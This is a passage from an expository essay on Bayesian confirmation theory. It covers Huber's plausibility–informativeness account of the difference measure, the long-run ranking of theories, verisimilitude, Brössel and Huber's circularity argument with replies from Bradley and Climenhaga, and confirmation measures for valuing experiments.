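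Huber finds both goals in two conditions for confirmation that Hempel considered. The first is that evidence confirms whatever it entails, which suits a search for plausible theories. The second is that evidence for a theory also confirms any stronger theory that entails it, which suits a search for informative ones. Together, the conditions imply that every sentence confirms every other. For example, "snow is white" entails "snow is white or the Moon is made of cheese", so it confirms that disjunction. "The Moon is made of cheese" also entails the disjunction, so "snow is white" confirms "the Moon is made of cheese". The same argument works for any two sentences. Hempel therefore gave up the second condition, while Huber looks for a way to weigh the two goals against each other.

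### Plausibility and informativeness

The difference measure already does this. Since P(¬H) = 1 − P(H), we can write

d = P(H|E) − P(H) = P(H|E) + P(¬H) − 1.

The term P(H|E) is the plausibility of the theory given the evidence, and P(¬H), Huber's measure of informativeness, is the total probability of the possibilities that the theory excludes. The same step, with P(H|¬E) in place of P(H), gives

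s = P(H|E) + P(¬H|¬E) − 1.

Here P(¬H|¬E) measures how informative the theory is about the evidence. It is the share, weighted by probability, of the possibilities outside E that the theory excludes, and it reaches 1 when the theory entails E.

Suppose that someone has rolled a fair die and the evidence is that the number is even:

| Hypothesis | Plausibility, P(H\|E) | Informativeness, P(¬H) | Informativeness about E, P(¬H\|¬E) | d | s |
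|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Six" | .33 | .83 | 1 | .17 | .33 |
| "Even" | 1 | .50 | 1 | .50 | 1 |
| "Two or more" | 1 | .17 | .33 | .17 | .33 |
| "One to six" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"Six" ties with "two or more" on both measures. It rules out more possibilities but is probably false, whereas "two or more" is certain. "Even" scores higher than either because it is certain and still excludes half of the possibilities. "One to six" scores zero because it excludes nothing.

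The hypotheses "six" and "even" show how the two kinds of informativeness differ. Both entail the evidence, that the number is even, so both are fully informative about it, but "six" is more informative about the die. Huber admits that it seems odd to count a complete theory of the world as no more informative about the data than a list of the data. He regards both kinds as sensible and doesn't choose between them.

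There is also a less obvious connection. Suppose that we accept H. If H is true, we gain the information in H, which is P(¬H). If H is false, we should have accepted ¬H, so we count the information in ¬H, which is P(H), as a loss. Weighting the gain and the loss by their probabilities given the evidence, we get an expected informativeness of

P(H|E) × P(¬H) − P(¬H|E) × P(H).

Replace P(¬H) by 1 − P(H) and P(¬H|E) by 1 − P(H|E), and multiply out:

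P(H|E) − P(H|E)P(H) − P(H) + P(H|E)P(H) = P(H|E) − P(H) = d.

For "six", the gain is 1/3 × 5/6 and the loss is 2/3 × 1/6, which leaves 1/6. If we measure informativeness by P(¬H|¬E) instead, the information in ¬H becomes P(H|¬E), and the same calculation gives s.

Huber concludes that d and s weigh plausibility and informativeness in the same way and differ only in which kind of informativeness they use. Part of the dispute about support is therefore about informativeness. Christensen and Joyce had proposed s for a different reason, to deal with evidence that people already know.

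Not every measure of information works here. Isaac Levi proposed P(¬H|E), but the expected value is then P(H|E)P(¬H|E) − P(¬H|E)P(H|E), which is always zero.

The result also depends on how we count the loss. If we subtract the information in a false theory when we accept it, instead of the information in its negation, the expected value is P(¬H) × [2P(H|E) − 1]. An even roll then gives "six" a score of −.28, although it doubles the probability of "six". Hempel proposed a rule of this form in 1960, with a different measure of information. So the derivation shows that we can read d as an expected gain, but not that a rational person has to count gains and losses in the way that yields d. Huber allows other ways of weighing the two goals.

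### The ordering of theories

To find out whether a measure leads to informative truth, Huber first defines the order in which it should eventually rank theories. The order depends on which world is the actual one:

- Every contingently true theory ranks above zero, and every contingently false one below zero. (A contingent theory is one that logic alone neither proves nor refutes.)
- If two contingent theories are both true, or both false, and one is logically stronger, then the stronger one ranks higher.
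- Logical truths and contradictions get exactly zero, whatever the evidence.

The complete true theory of the world is therefore at the top. The order is partial because it doesn't rank two true theories if neither entails the other. A measure "reveals" the order if, for any two theories, it ranks them correctly after finitely many pieces of data and never changes its ranking again, though we may never know that we have reached this point.

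Suppose H₁ is the theory that a new drug lowers blood pressure by relaxing the artery walls, and H₂ is only that it lowers blood pressure, so H₁ entails H₂. Suppose also that their priors are .1 and .5, that both are true, and that evidence about the mechanism comes in more slowly than evidence about the effect. The table gives each pair of values with H₁ first.

| Posteriors | d | P(H\|E)/P(H), for r | F |
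|---|---|---|---|
| .90 and .99 | .80 and .49 | 9 and 1.98 | .976 and .980 |
| .99 and .9999 | .89 and .50 | 9.9 and 2.00 | .9978 and .9998 |
| Limit: 1 and 1 | .90 and .50 | 10 and 2 | 1 and 1 |

Under d, the stronger theory, H₁, is well ahead and stays ahead. The ratio behind r also favours it. But F tends to 1 for both theories, and in the first two rows it puts the weaker one, H₂, slightly ahead. H₁ starts with odds of 9 to 1 against it and H₂ with even odds, so F ranks H₁ higher only when the remaining odds against H₁ are less than nine times the remaining odds against H₂. If doubts about the mechanism fade slowly enough, H₁ never takes a permanent lead under F, and H₂ may stay ahead for ever. If the evidence proves both theories, F gives them the same score.

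Now suppose that the drug has no effect on blood pressure, so both theories are false:

| Posteriors | d | P(H\|E)/P(H), for r | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| .001 and .02 | −.099 and −.48 | .01 and .04 | −.982 and −.960 |
| .00001 and .001 | −.100 and −.499 | .0001 and .002 | −.9998 and −.998 |
| Limit: 0 and 0 | −.10 and −.50 | 0 and 0 | −1 and −1 |

Here d again ranks the stronger theory higher, because −.10 is greater than −.50. F and the ratio both rank it lower in the first two rows, and each gives the two theories the same value in the limit.

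The reason d always succeeds is easy to see from the difference between the two scores:

d for H₁ − d for H₂ = [P(H₂) − P(H₁)] − [P(H₂|E) − P(H₁|E)].

The first bracket never changes, and here it is .4. Huber assumes that the prior gives every consistent claim a probability above zero, so this bracket is positive whenever H₁ is strictly stronger than H₂. If both theories are true or both are false, their posteriors converge to the same value, so the second bracket shrinks to zero and eventually falls below .4 and stays there.

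The measure s equals d/P(¬E), and Carnap's relevance measure equals d × P(E). For a given body of evidence, both therefore rank theories exactly as d does, so they reveal the ordering too. The measure r reveals it only for true theories, while l and F fail for both true and false ones. Z, which Huber doesn't discuss, also fails for both because, like F, it tends to 1 for every true theory and to −1 for every false one.

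### Demarcation and continuity

Huber also proves a more general result about measures that depend on plausibility and informativeness, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Given separating data, such a measure reveals the ordering in almost every world if it meets two conditions.

*Demarcation* requires a theory to score zero if it has the highest informativeness and the lowest plausibility, as a contradiction does, or the lowest informativeness and the highest plausibility, as a logical truth does. A score of zero is the boundary between good theories and bad ones.

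*Continuity*, which Brössel showed to be incompatible with logicality, requires that for every margin ε there is a margin δ such that a theory scores higher than its rival whenever it is more informative by over ε and less plausible by under δ. For d, δ can equal ε, since d adds the two quantities. No δ works for F, because once both posteriors are close to 1, a tiny difference between them can outweigh any difference between the priors.

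Continuity is stronger than the proof requires. It is enough if informativeness decides the comparison when the posteriors approach 1 or 0, and even that is not strictly necessary. But scientists have to compare theories while the posteriors are still somewhere in between. Huber argues that because we never know when the posteriors will settle, we should always be prepared for it and so always respect continuity. In *Assessing theories, Bayes style* (2008), he concedes that this argument isn't conclusive. A conclusive argument would show that the two conditions are necessary and sufficient for reaching the most informative true theory as soon as possible, and he has no proof of that.

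This gap matters, because a great many formulas pass the long-run test. One of them is

P(H|E)² + P(¬H) − 1.

This function meets both conditions and eventually ranks theories in Huber's order. But it isn't a relevance measure, because it gives −.25 when the prior is .5 and the evidence is irrelevant. The long-run test can therefore count against F, but it can't single out d or explain why support should depend on whether the evidence raises the theory's probability.

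### The likelihood ratio loses

Huber's result counts against l, which other arguments favour. He remarks that l seems to do best when philosophers test measures against conditions they find plausible, but much worse on the factual question of which measures lead to informative truth. Both results come from logicality, the property that makes F attractive as an extension of deductive logic but also makes it fail on the factual question.

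A defender of F can reasonably reply that measuring evidence is different from measuring a theory's value. If security camera footage proves that Smith was in the room, it also proves that somebody was in the room. The first conclusion is more useful to a detective, but the footage is conclusive for both. We can use F to judge the footage and then prefer the more informative conclusion on separate grounds.

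The limiting values of d support this reply. For a true theory, d tends to 1 − P(H), which is the theory's informativeness before anyone collected data. In the long run, then, the evidence only separates true theories from false ones, and the ranking within each group depends entirely on the priors. That may be a sensible way to choose theories, but it is a strange way to measure how strongly the evidence supports them.

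So the argument against F succeeds only if degrees of support are supposed to guide our choice of theories and informativeness is one of the things we want in a theory. The second premise is very plausible for science. A defender of F should reject the first, and Huber himself later became sceptical about the value of confirmation.

### False theories and closeness to the truth

The ranking of false theories is the weakest part of Huber's ordering. He argues that one refuted theory can be better than another, since almost every interesting theory in physics has turned out to be false and we still think physics has progressed. That seems right, but logical strength is a poor guide to progress. If the drug has no effect on blood pressure, it's hard to see why the false theory that adds a false mechanism should be better than the one that doesn't.

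Suppose there are eight planets. Huber's ordering ranks "there are nine planets, and the Moon is made of cheese" above "there are nine planets" because it is the stronger claim. But it doesn't rank "there are nine planets" against "there are nine hundred", even though nine is closer to the truth, because neither claim entails the other. By Huber's standard, d also gave the right result when a theorist added an irrelevant claim about a raffle and the failed prediction then counted less against the theory.

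If we drop the requirement about false theories, r passes as well. Brössel drops it in an article on coherence, keeping only Huber's requirements that true theories rank above false ones and that informative truths rank above uninformative ones. He argues that two measures of the coherence between a theory and the data are good measures of a theory's value. One is Shogenji's, the ratio P(H|E)/P(H) on which r is based.

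Philosophers call closeness to the whole truth verisimilitude, or truthlikeness. Zamora-Bonilla (2013), in *Why are good theories good?*, compares earlier work on it with Huber's attempt to capture both goals in a single measure. His own approach also combines plausibility with informativeness, but by division. As he explains in Mapping Ignorance's *Closer to the truth (3)* (2025), he measures the similarity of two propositions by the probability that both are true, divided by the probability that at least one is. He then multiplies the similarity of H to the evidence E by the similarity of E to the whole truth, T. Since T entails E, the result is

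[P(H and E)/P(H or E)] × [P(T)/P(E)] = P(T) × P(H|E)/P(H or E).

P(T) is the same for every hypothesis, so we can drop it and compare theories by P(H|E)/P(H or E).

For the even roll of the die, this gives 2 for "even", 1.2 for "two or more", 1 for "one to six" and .67 for "six". Under d and s, "six" tied with "two or more". Here "six" scores lower than even the empty claim "one to six", although the roll supports "six". According to Mapping Ignorance's *Closer to the truth (4)*, a good theory should beat such empty claims by as much as possible, but scientists who speculate too boldly risk moving further from the truth.

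If the total evidence becomes more and more improbable as data accumulate, P(H or E) approaches P(H), and this measure approaches r, the ratio P(H|E)/P(H). For the two theories about the drug, it tends to 10 and 2 if they are true and to 0 for both if they are false. It therefore doesn't reward adding false claims to a false theory, but it gives "nine planets" and "nine hundred planets" the same score of zero once astronomers have counted the planets. Neither approach explains how one refuted theory can be closer to the truth than another.

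### Permission and obligation

Zamora-Bonilla also objects to Huber's link between confirmation and acceptance. In Huber's theory, H is acceptable if it is at least as plausible and at least as informative as its negation, and strictly more so in at least one respect. If P(¬H) measures informativeness, H must have a posterior of at least .5 and a prior of at most .5, and the two cannot both equal .5. After the even roll, "even" is acceptable, but "six" is too implausible and "two or more" is too uninformative. Huber concedes that hardly any example from science reaches a posterior of .5, and he also develops a version that uses grades of disbelief instead of probabilities.

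Huber doesn't use "accept" to mean "believe". He compares choosing a theory to buying wine, where we want high quality at a low price. But knowing which bottles are favourable deals doesn't tell us which one to buy.

Zamora-Bonilla replies that "acceptable" can mean either that we are allowed to accept a theory or that we are obliged to. Huber's comparison with wine fits the first meaning. So does his logic, which allows two incompatible theories to be acceptable on the same evidence, since nobody could be obliged to accept both. But his original question was why we *should* stick to well-confirmed theories, which sounds more like a question about obligation.

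Zamora-Bonilla also argues that acceptance always involves pragmatic criteria. An engineer who designs a bridge accepts Newton's mechanics, although it is strictly false, because its errors are far too small to matter and the calculations are easier than Einstein's. A physicist who studies black holes has the same evidence but can't accept it. Plausibility and informativeness alone don't explain this difference, which depends on what each of them needs the theory for.

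## Whether confirmation adds anything to rational belief

Huber (2005) found that some measures of incremental confirmation, such as d, lead to informative true theories, but that incremental confirmation in general does not. In *Bayesian Confirmation*, Brössel and Huber (2015) were more pessimistic, concluding that no measure of support adds anything to the rules Bayesians already accept for rational belief. Those rules require degrees of belief to obey the laws of probability, and require someone who learns E to replace P(H) with P(H|E), or to follow a similar rule if E remains uncertain. Together, they settle how strongly anyone should believe H.

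Brössel and Huber direct this argument at the use of confirmation as a guide to what to believe and which experiments to run. They allow that confirmation might still describe how evidence relates to hypotheses, but they doubt it because psychologists have found that people often break the laws of probability.

### The circularity argument

Suppose NASA announces that data from a probe confirm that there is water on the Moon. Most people would take this as a reason to believe that there is. Hempel also saw confirmation as a guide to belief when he wrote in 1945 that an analysis of it would help to find standards of rational belief.

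Brössel and Huber object that Bayesians define confirmation by means of degrees of belief, so we can't use it to work out what those degrees should be. Suppose a geologist gives water on the Moon a probability of .2, and the data a probability of .9 if there is water and .3 if there isn't. Then d is .23, but to calculate it she needs the posterior, .43, which is already how strongly she should believe there is water. F is .5 and requires only the two likelihoods, but these are also among her degrees of belief, and she can't calculate a posterior from F without her prior.

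Replacing a person's actual degrees of belief with the ones she ought to have doesn't help, because we would then need to know what she ought to believe before we could say whether the data confirm anything.

The argument is sound for someone who knows all her own probabilities, and Brössel and Huber explicitly grant the geologist this knowledge. One can avoid the conclusion by defining confirmation with some other kind of probability, or by finding a different use for confirmation.

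### Probabilities that are not degrees of belief

Huber (2005), in *Subjective Probabilities as Basis for Scientific Reasoning?*, had already argued that if scientific reasoning is probabilistic, we must give up the subjective interpretation of probability to get confirmation right. The replacement has to be largely independent of people's beliefs but connected to them closely enough to guide them. Brössel and Huber consider three candidates and reject them all.

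Colin Howson and Peter Urbach adopt a familiar reply to the problem of old evidence, and measure support by the effect that learning E would have on someone who didn't yet know it. Even if we could work out what a person would have believed without E, we would have to start from what she actually believes, so the measure would still be circular.

Hawthorne (2005) argues in *Degree-of-belief and degree-of-support* that Bayesians need two kinds of probability, one for making decisions and one for measuring how strongly evidence supports hypotheses. Brössel and Huber reply that Hawthorne gives no way to find the values of the second kind, and no reason to think it exists except that it would solve the problem of old evidence. They call this a "deus ex machina" strategy, meaning that it solves a problem by postulating a solution.

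Brössel and Huber make a similar complaint about Timothy Williamson's evidential probability, which measures something like how plausible a hypothesis is before anyone investigates it. Williamson also treats knowledge as a basic notion that we can't define, but they don't object to that, because hardly anyone doubts that knowledge exists.

Williamson argues against one obvious alternative, that evidential probabilities are the degrees of belief an ideally rational agent with our evidence would have. In Eder's reconstruction, in *Evidential Probabilities and Credences*, the argument starts from a logical truth so complicated that, on our evidence, probably nobody is confident of it. Adding a logical truth to a claim doesn't change the claim's probability, so "it is true, and nobody is confident of it" is also probable. But an ideal agent can't be confident of that combination, so no ideal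 agent could have our evidence.

Eder replies that evidential probabilities could still be the degrees of belief we *ought* to have, whether or not any ideal agent could have them. This would save a Bayesian interpretation of evidential probability, but it would also bring back the circularity.

Climenhaga (2023), in *Epistemic probabilities are degrees of support, not degrees of (rational) belief*, gives a better reason to believe in probabilities of this kind. Clark draws a white ball from an urn and puts it back. Only afterwards does he learn that someone chose the urn by tossing a coin, and that it was either urn 1, with one white ball and two black, or urn 2, with two white and one black. He calculates the probability of urn 1 as

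(1/2 × 1/3) / (1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3) = 1/3.

This is plainly right, but the likelihoods of 1/3 and 2/3 are not Clark's degrees of belief. He is already certain that the ball was white, and he had never thought about the two urns before the draw. To rule out the possibility that the likelihoods are the degrees of belief he should have had at the very start of his life, Climenhaga imagines Ernest, who was pulled from an urn as a baby holding a white ball and knew this before he had any degrees of belief. Ernest can later make the same calculation, although there was never a time when he should have been unsure about the ball.

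Climenhaga concludes that these probabilities are relations between propositions that hold regardless of what anyone believes and determine what it is rational to believe. We need not assume that they are precise, or that we can know them without experience. This is a good answer to the charge of merely postulating a solution, because we can't easily explain Clark's calculation without such probabilities. It helps less with scientific theories, where nothing like the contents of an urn fixes the probabilities.

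Even if these probabilities exist, they don't give the measures of support a role in determining rational belief. Climenhaga uses "degree of support" for the conditional probability P(H|E), which is absolute confirmation. If the evidential probability of water on the Moon, given everything we know, is .43, then .43 is how strongly we should believe in it, however much of that came from the probe. Brössel and Huber make a similar point about the one alternative they accept, a person's initial degrees of belief, which together with her total evidence already determine what she should believe now.

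*What Is Bayesian Confirmation for?* (Bradley 2018) proposes basing confirmation on physical chances. Suppose a coin has a .7 chance of landing heads if machine 1 tosses it and a .5 chance otherwise. The fact that machine 1 is tossing the coin then confirms "heads", whatever anyone believes, and someone who knows the chances should match her degrees of belief to them.

That removes the circularity, but the rational degree of belief comes entirely from the chance of .7. Someone who knows that chance and learns that machine 1 is tossing the coin should believe "heads" to degree .7. If she knows only that machine 1 raises the chance of heads, she can tell that her probability should go up, but not how far. The proposal is also limited in scope, since chance in this sense doesn't apply to whether general relativity is true.

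Bradley acknowledges that the chance of machine 1 tossing the coin may not exist, and suggests adapting the definition to cover such cases. The missing chance matters for the choice of measure because we need it to calculate d or r, but not F. If we see heads, F gives the support for the hypothesis that machine 1 tossed the coin as (.7 − .5)/(.7 + .5), or .17, which we can calculate from the chances of heads alone.

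### When we don't know what someone believes

In the next reply, Bradley accepts that confirmation depends on degrees of belief, but drops the assumption that we know them all. Suppose we know that a rational physicist gave general relativity a probability of .5 in 1918 and saw the eclipse photographs in 1919. We can't say whether her probability should now be above .5 until we learn whether the photographs confirm the theory for her. We can often know this without knowing her exact likelihoods, just as we can know that something is red without knowing whether it is scarlet or maroon.

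This reply works, but it concerns what we can say about the physicist, not what she can learn about her own beliefs. Bradley adds that such statements are even more useful for describing a whole scientific community, since nobody could list every member's degrees of belief. If E confirms H for every member, we can say that E confirms H for the community.

This is safe if each member responds to E separately, but it can fail if they pool their opinions first. Suppose one scientist gives E a probability of .9, and H a probability of .2 if E is true and .1 if it is false. Another gives E a probability of .1, and H a probability of .9 if E is true and .8 if it is false. E supports H for both of them. If we average their joint probabilities for H and E, however, H has a probability of .50, and learning E lowers it to .27.

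Bradley's examples need only the yes-or-no notion of confirmation, on which all relevance measures agree, so they give no reason to choose one measure over another. But a degree of confirmation would tell us more. If we know that the physicist's prior was .5 and that F is .64, we can calculate that the likelihood ratio, (1 + F)/(1 − F), is about 4.5 and that her posterior should be .82.

We could get the same answer from d, which is .32. But if two of her colleagues agree with her about the likelihoods and have priors of .1 and .9, F is still .64 for both, while d is .23 for the first and .08 for the second. An author can therefore report a single F to readers who have different priors but agree about the likelihoods.

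Brössel and Huber might reply that the author could publish the two likelihoods instead. They would be right, so F is only a convenience here. But the reader still learns something about what to believe. They overlook this because their argument starts with someone who already has all her likelihoods.

### Explaining a change of mind

Bradley also argues that confirmation is useful even when we know all the details. Suppose a scientist's probability for H went up after she learned E. We could explain this by saying that E confirms H, or by saying that E had a probability of 1 if H was true and .25 if H was false. Bradley thinks the first explanation can be better because it leaves out details that don't matter. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made a similar point about a square peg that doesn't fit into a round hole. The peg's shape explains this better than a list of its molecules would.

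There are several accounts of why a less detailed explanation can be better. One is that it would still hold if the likelihoods had been slightly different. Another is that it fits the question, which was why the probability went up instead of down. Bradley prefers a third, that it covers more cases, since it applies whenever E confirms H and not only when the likelihoods are 1 and .25.

Bradley reports a referee's objection that neither explanation really explains anything. One reason to suspect this is that "E confirms H" just means that learning E would raise the probability of H. Bradley answers that the scientist's earlier probabilities, together with her rule for revising them, cause the later ones. That seems right, and the explanation also rules out others, such as that she gave in to pressure from colleagues. But it isn't very deep, and someone who wants to know *why* E confirms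 H for her will soon ask about the likelihoods.

This use, too, needs only the yes-or-no notion if we want to explain only the direction of the change. To explain its size, we need a degree of confirmation, so the choice of measure matters. The physicist and her two colleagues raised their probabilities by .32, .23 and .08. Citing d can't explain these increases, because they are the values of d, but we can explain them by saying that the evidence was equally strong for all three, with an F of .64, and that they started from different priors.

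### Choosing experiments

The yes-or-no notion of confirmation is no use for choosing between experiments. If an experiment has two possible outcomes and bears on H at all, one outcome supports H and the other counts against it. To compare two such experiments, we need to know how strongly each outcome would support H or count against it.

Brössel and Huber show how F could do this. They suggest that the value of an outcome is the difference it would make to someone's degree of belief in H. We can then average over the outcomes, weighting each by its probability:

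value of the experiment = F(H, E) × P(E) + F(H, ¬E) × P(¬E).

Suppose that H has a prior of .5, and that E has a probability of .9 if H is true and .2 if it is false. Then P(E) is .55, and F is .64 for E and −.78 for ¬E. The average of the two scores, weighted by the probabilities of E and ¬E, is .35 − .35, or zero. If we ignore the signs, the average is .35 + .35, or .70.

Brössel and Huber's 2014 preprint of *Bayesian Confirmation* gives the formula with plain brackets and no absolute-value bars, so the minus sign stays. Taken literally, the formula can't be right. Write p and q for the two likelihoods again, and it simplifies to

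[2P(H) − 1] × (p − q)² / [(p + q)(2 − p − q)].

When the prior is .5, the first bracket is zero, so every experiment is worthless, even one that is certain to prove or refute H. When the prior is lower, every informative experiment has a negative value, so it would be better to run no experiment. Because a test of H is also a test of ¬H, the same experiment has opposite values depending on whether we take H or ¬H as the hypothesis.

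One easy repair is to ignore the signs, since the "difference" that an outcome makes is naturally read as a size. Another repair follows Good, who averaged the weight of evidence in favour of the truth. We count support for whichever of H and ¬H is true as a gain and support for the other as a loss. For F, this average is the second part of the formula above and doesn't depend on the prior.

| Prior, P(H) | F, signs kept | F, signs ignored | F in favour of the truth | d, signs ignored |
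|---|---|---|---|---|
| .1 | −.40 | .74 | .49 | .13 |
| .5 | 0 | .70 | .49 | .35 |
| .9 | .40 | .66 | .49 | .13 |

Confirmation therefore seems useful for assessing the value of experiments, but Brössel and Huber argue that confirmation theorists have ruled out this use themselves. An experiment is valuable for the support it might still provide. Old evidence, which we are already certain of, can't provide any more, so a measure of this value *should* give it a score of zero. Yet many confirmation theorists treat that score as a problem to solve, and Christensen wanted to capture the support that a hypothesis already receives. Brössel and Huber conclude that these theorists must be trying to measure something other than the value of experiments.

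Bradley replies that this doesn't follow, because one can want to measure both. Christensen asked for a measure that goes beyond potential support, not one that leaves it out. Bradley also points out that Brössel and Huber's view has an odd consequence, since Bayesians who analysed only the support from evidence they already have couldn't say that an even number on the next roll of a die would support "six". Even if the problem of old evidence had no solution, we would still have a useful measure of potential support, though "confirmation" might be a poor name for it.

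Bradley is right about this, but Brössel and Huber have a point against anyone who wants one measure for both purposes. In Christensen's example of the hidden die, suppose someone is already 99% sure that the number is three or less and could look to check. The average size of s is still .33. But looking will almost certainly make hardly any difference to her probability for "odd", and the average size of d is only .007. The measure s is attractive for old evidence because it is stable, but this stability also makes it useless for deciding whether to look. We can avoid this problem by using different measures for the two purposes.

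Brössel and Huber leave open which measure is best for valuing experiments, and the choice can make a large difference. Suppose a laboratory can run only one of two tests. The first concerns a hypothesis with a prior of .5, and a positive result has a probability of .8 if the hypothesis is true and .3 if it is false. The second concerns a hypothesis with a prior of .01, and the corresponding probabilities are .9 and .2. If we ignore signs, the second test has the higher average F (.75 against .50), but the first has the higher average d (.25 against .014).

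The second test is more reliable, but it would move the probability of the long shot only to .04 or .001. If the value of an outcome is the difference it makes to someone's degree of belief, as Brössel and Huber suggest, then d fits their description better than F does. F better suits a laboratory that wants to buy a test for many users with different priors, but the laboratory would still have to choose between the scales of F and l, which can rank averages differently.
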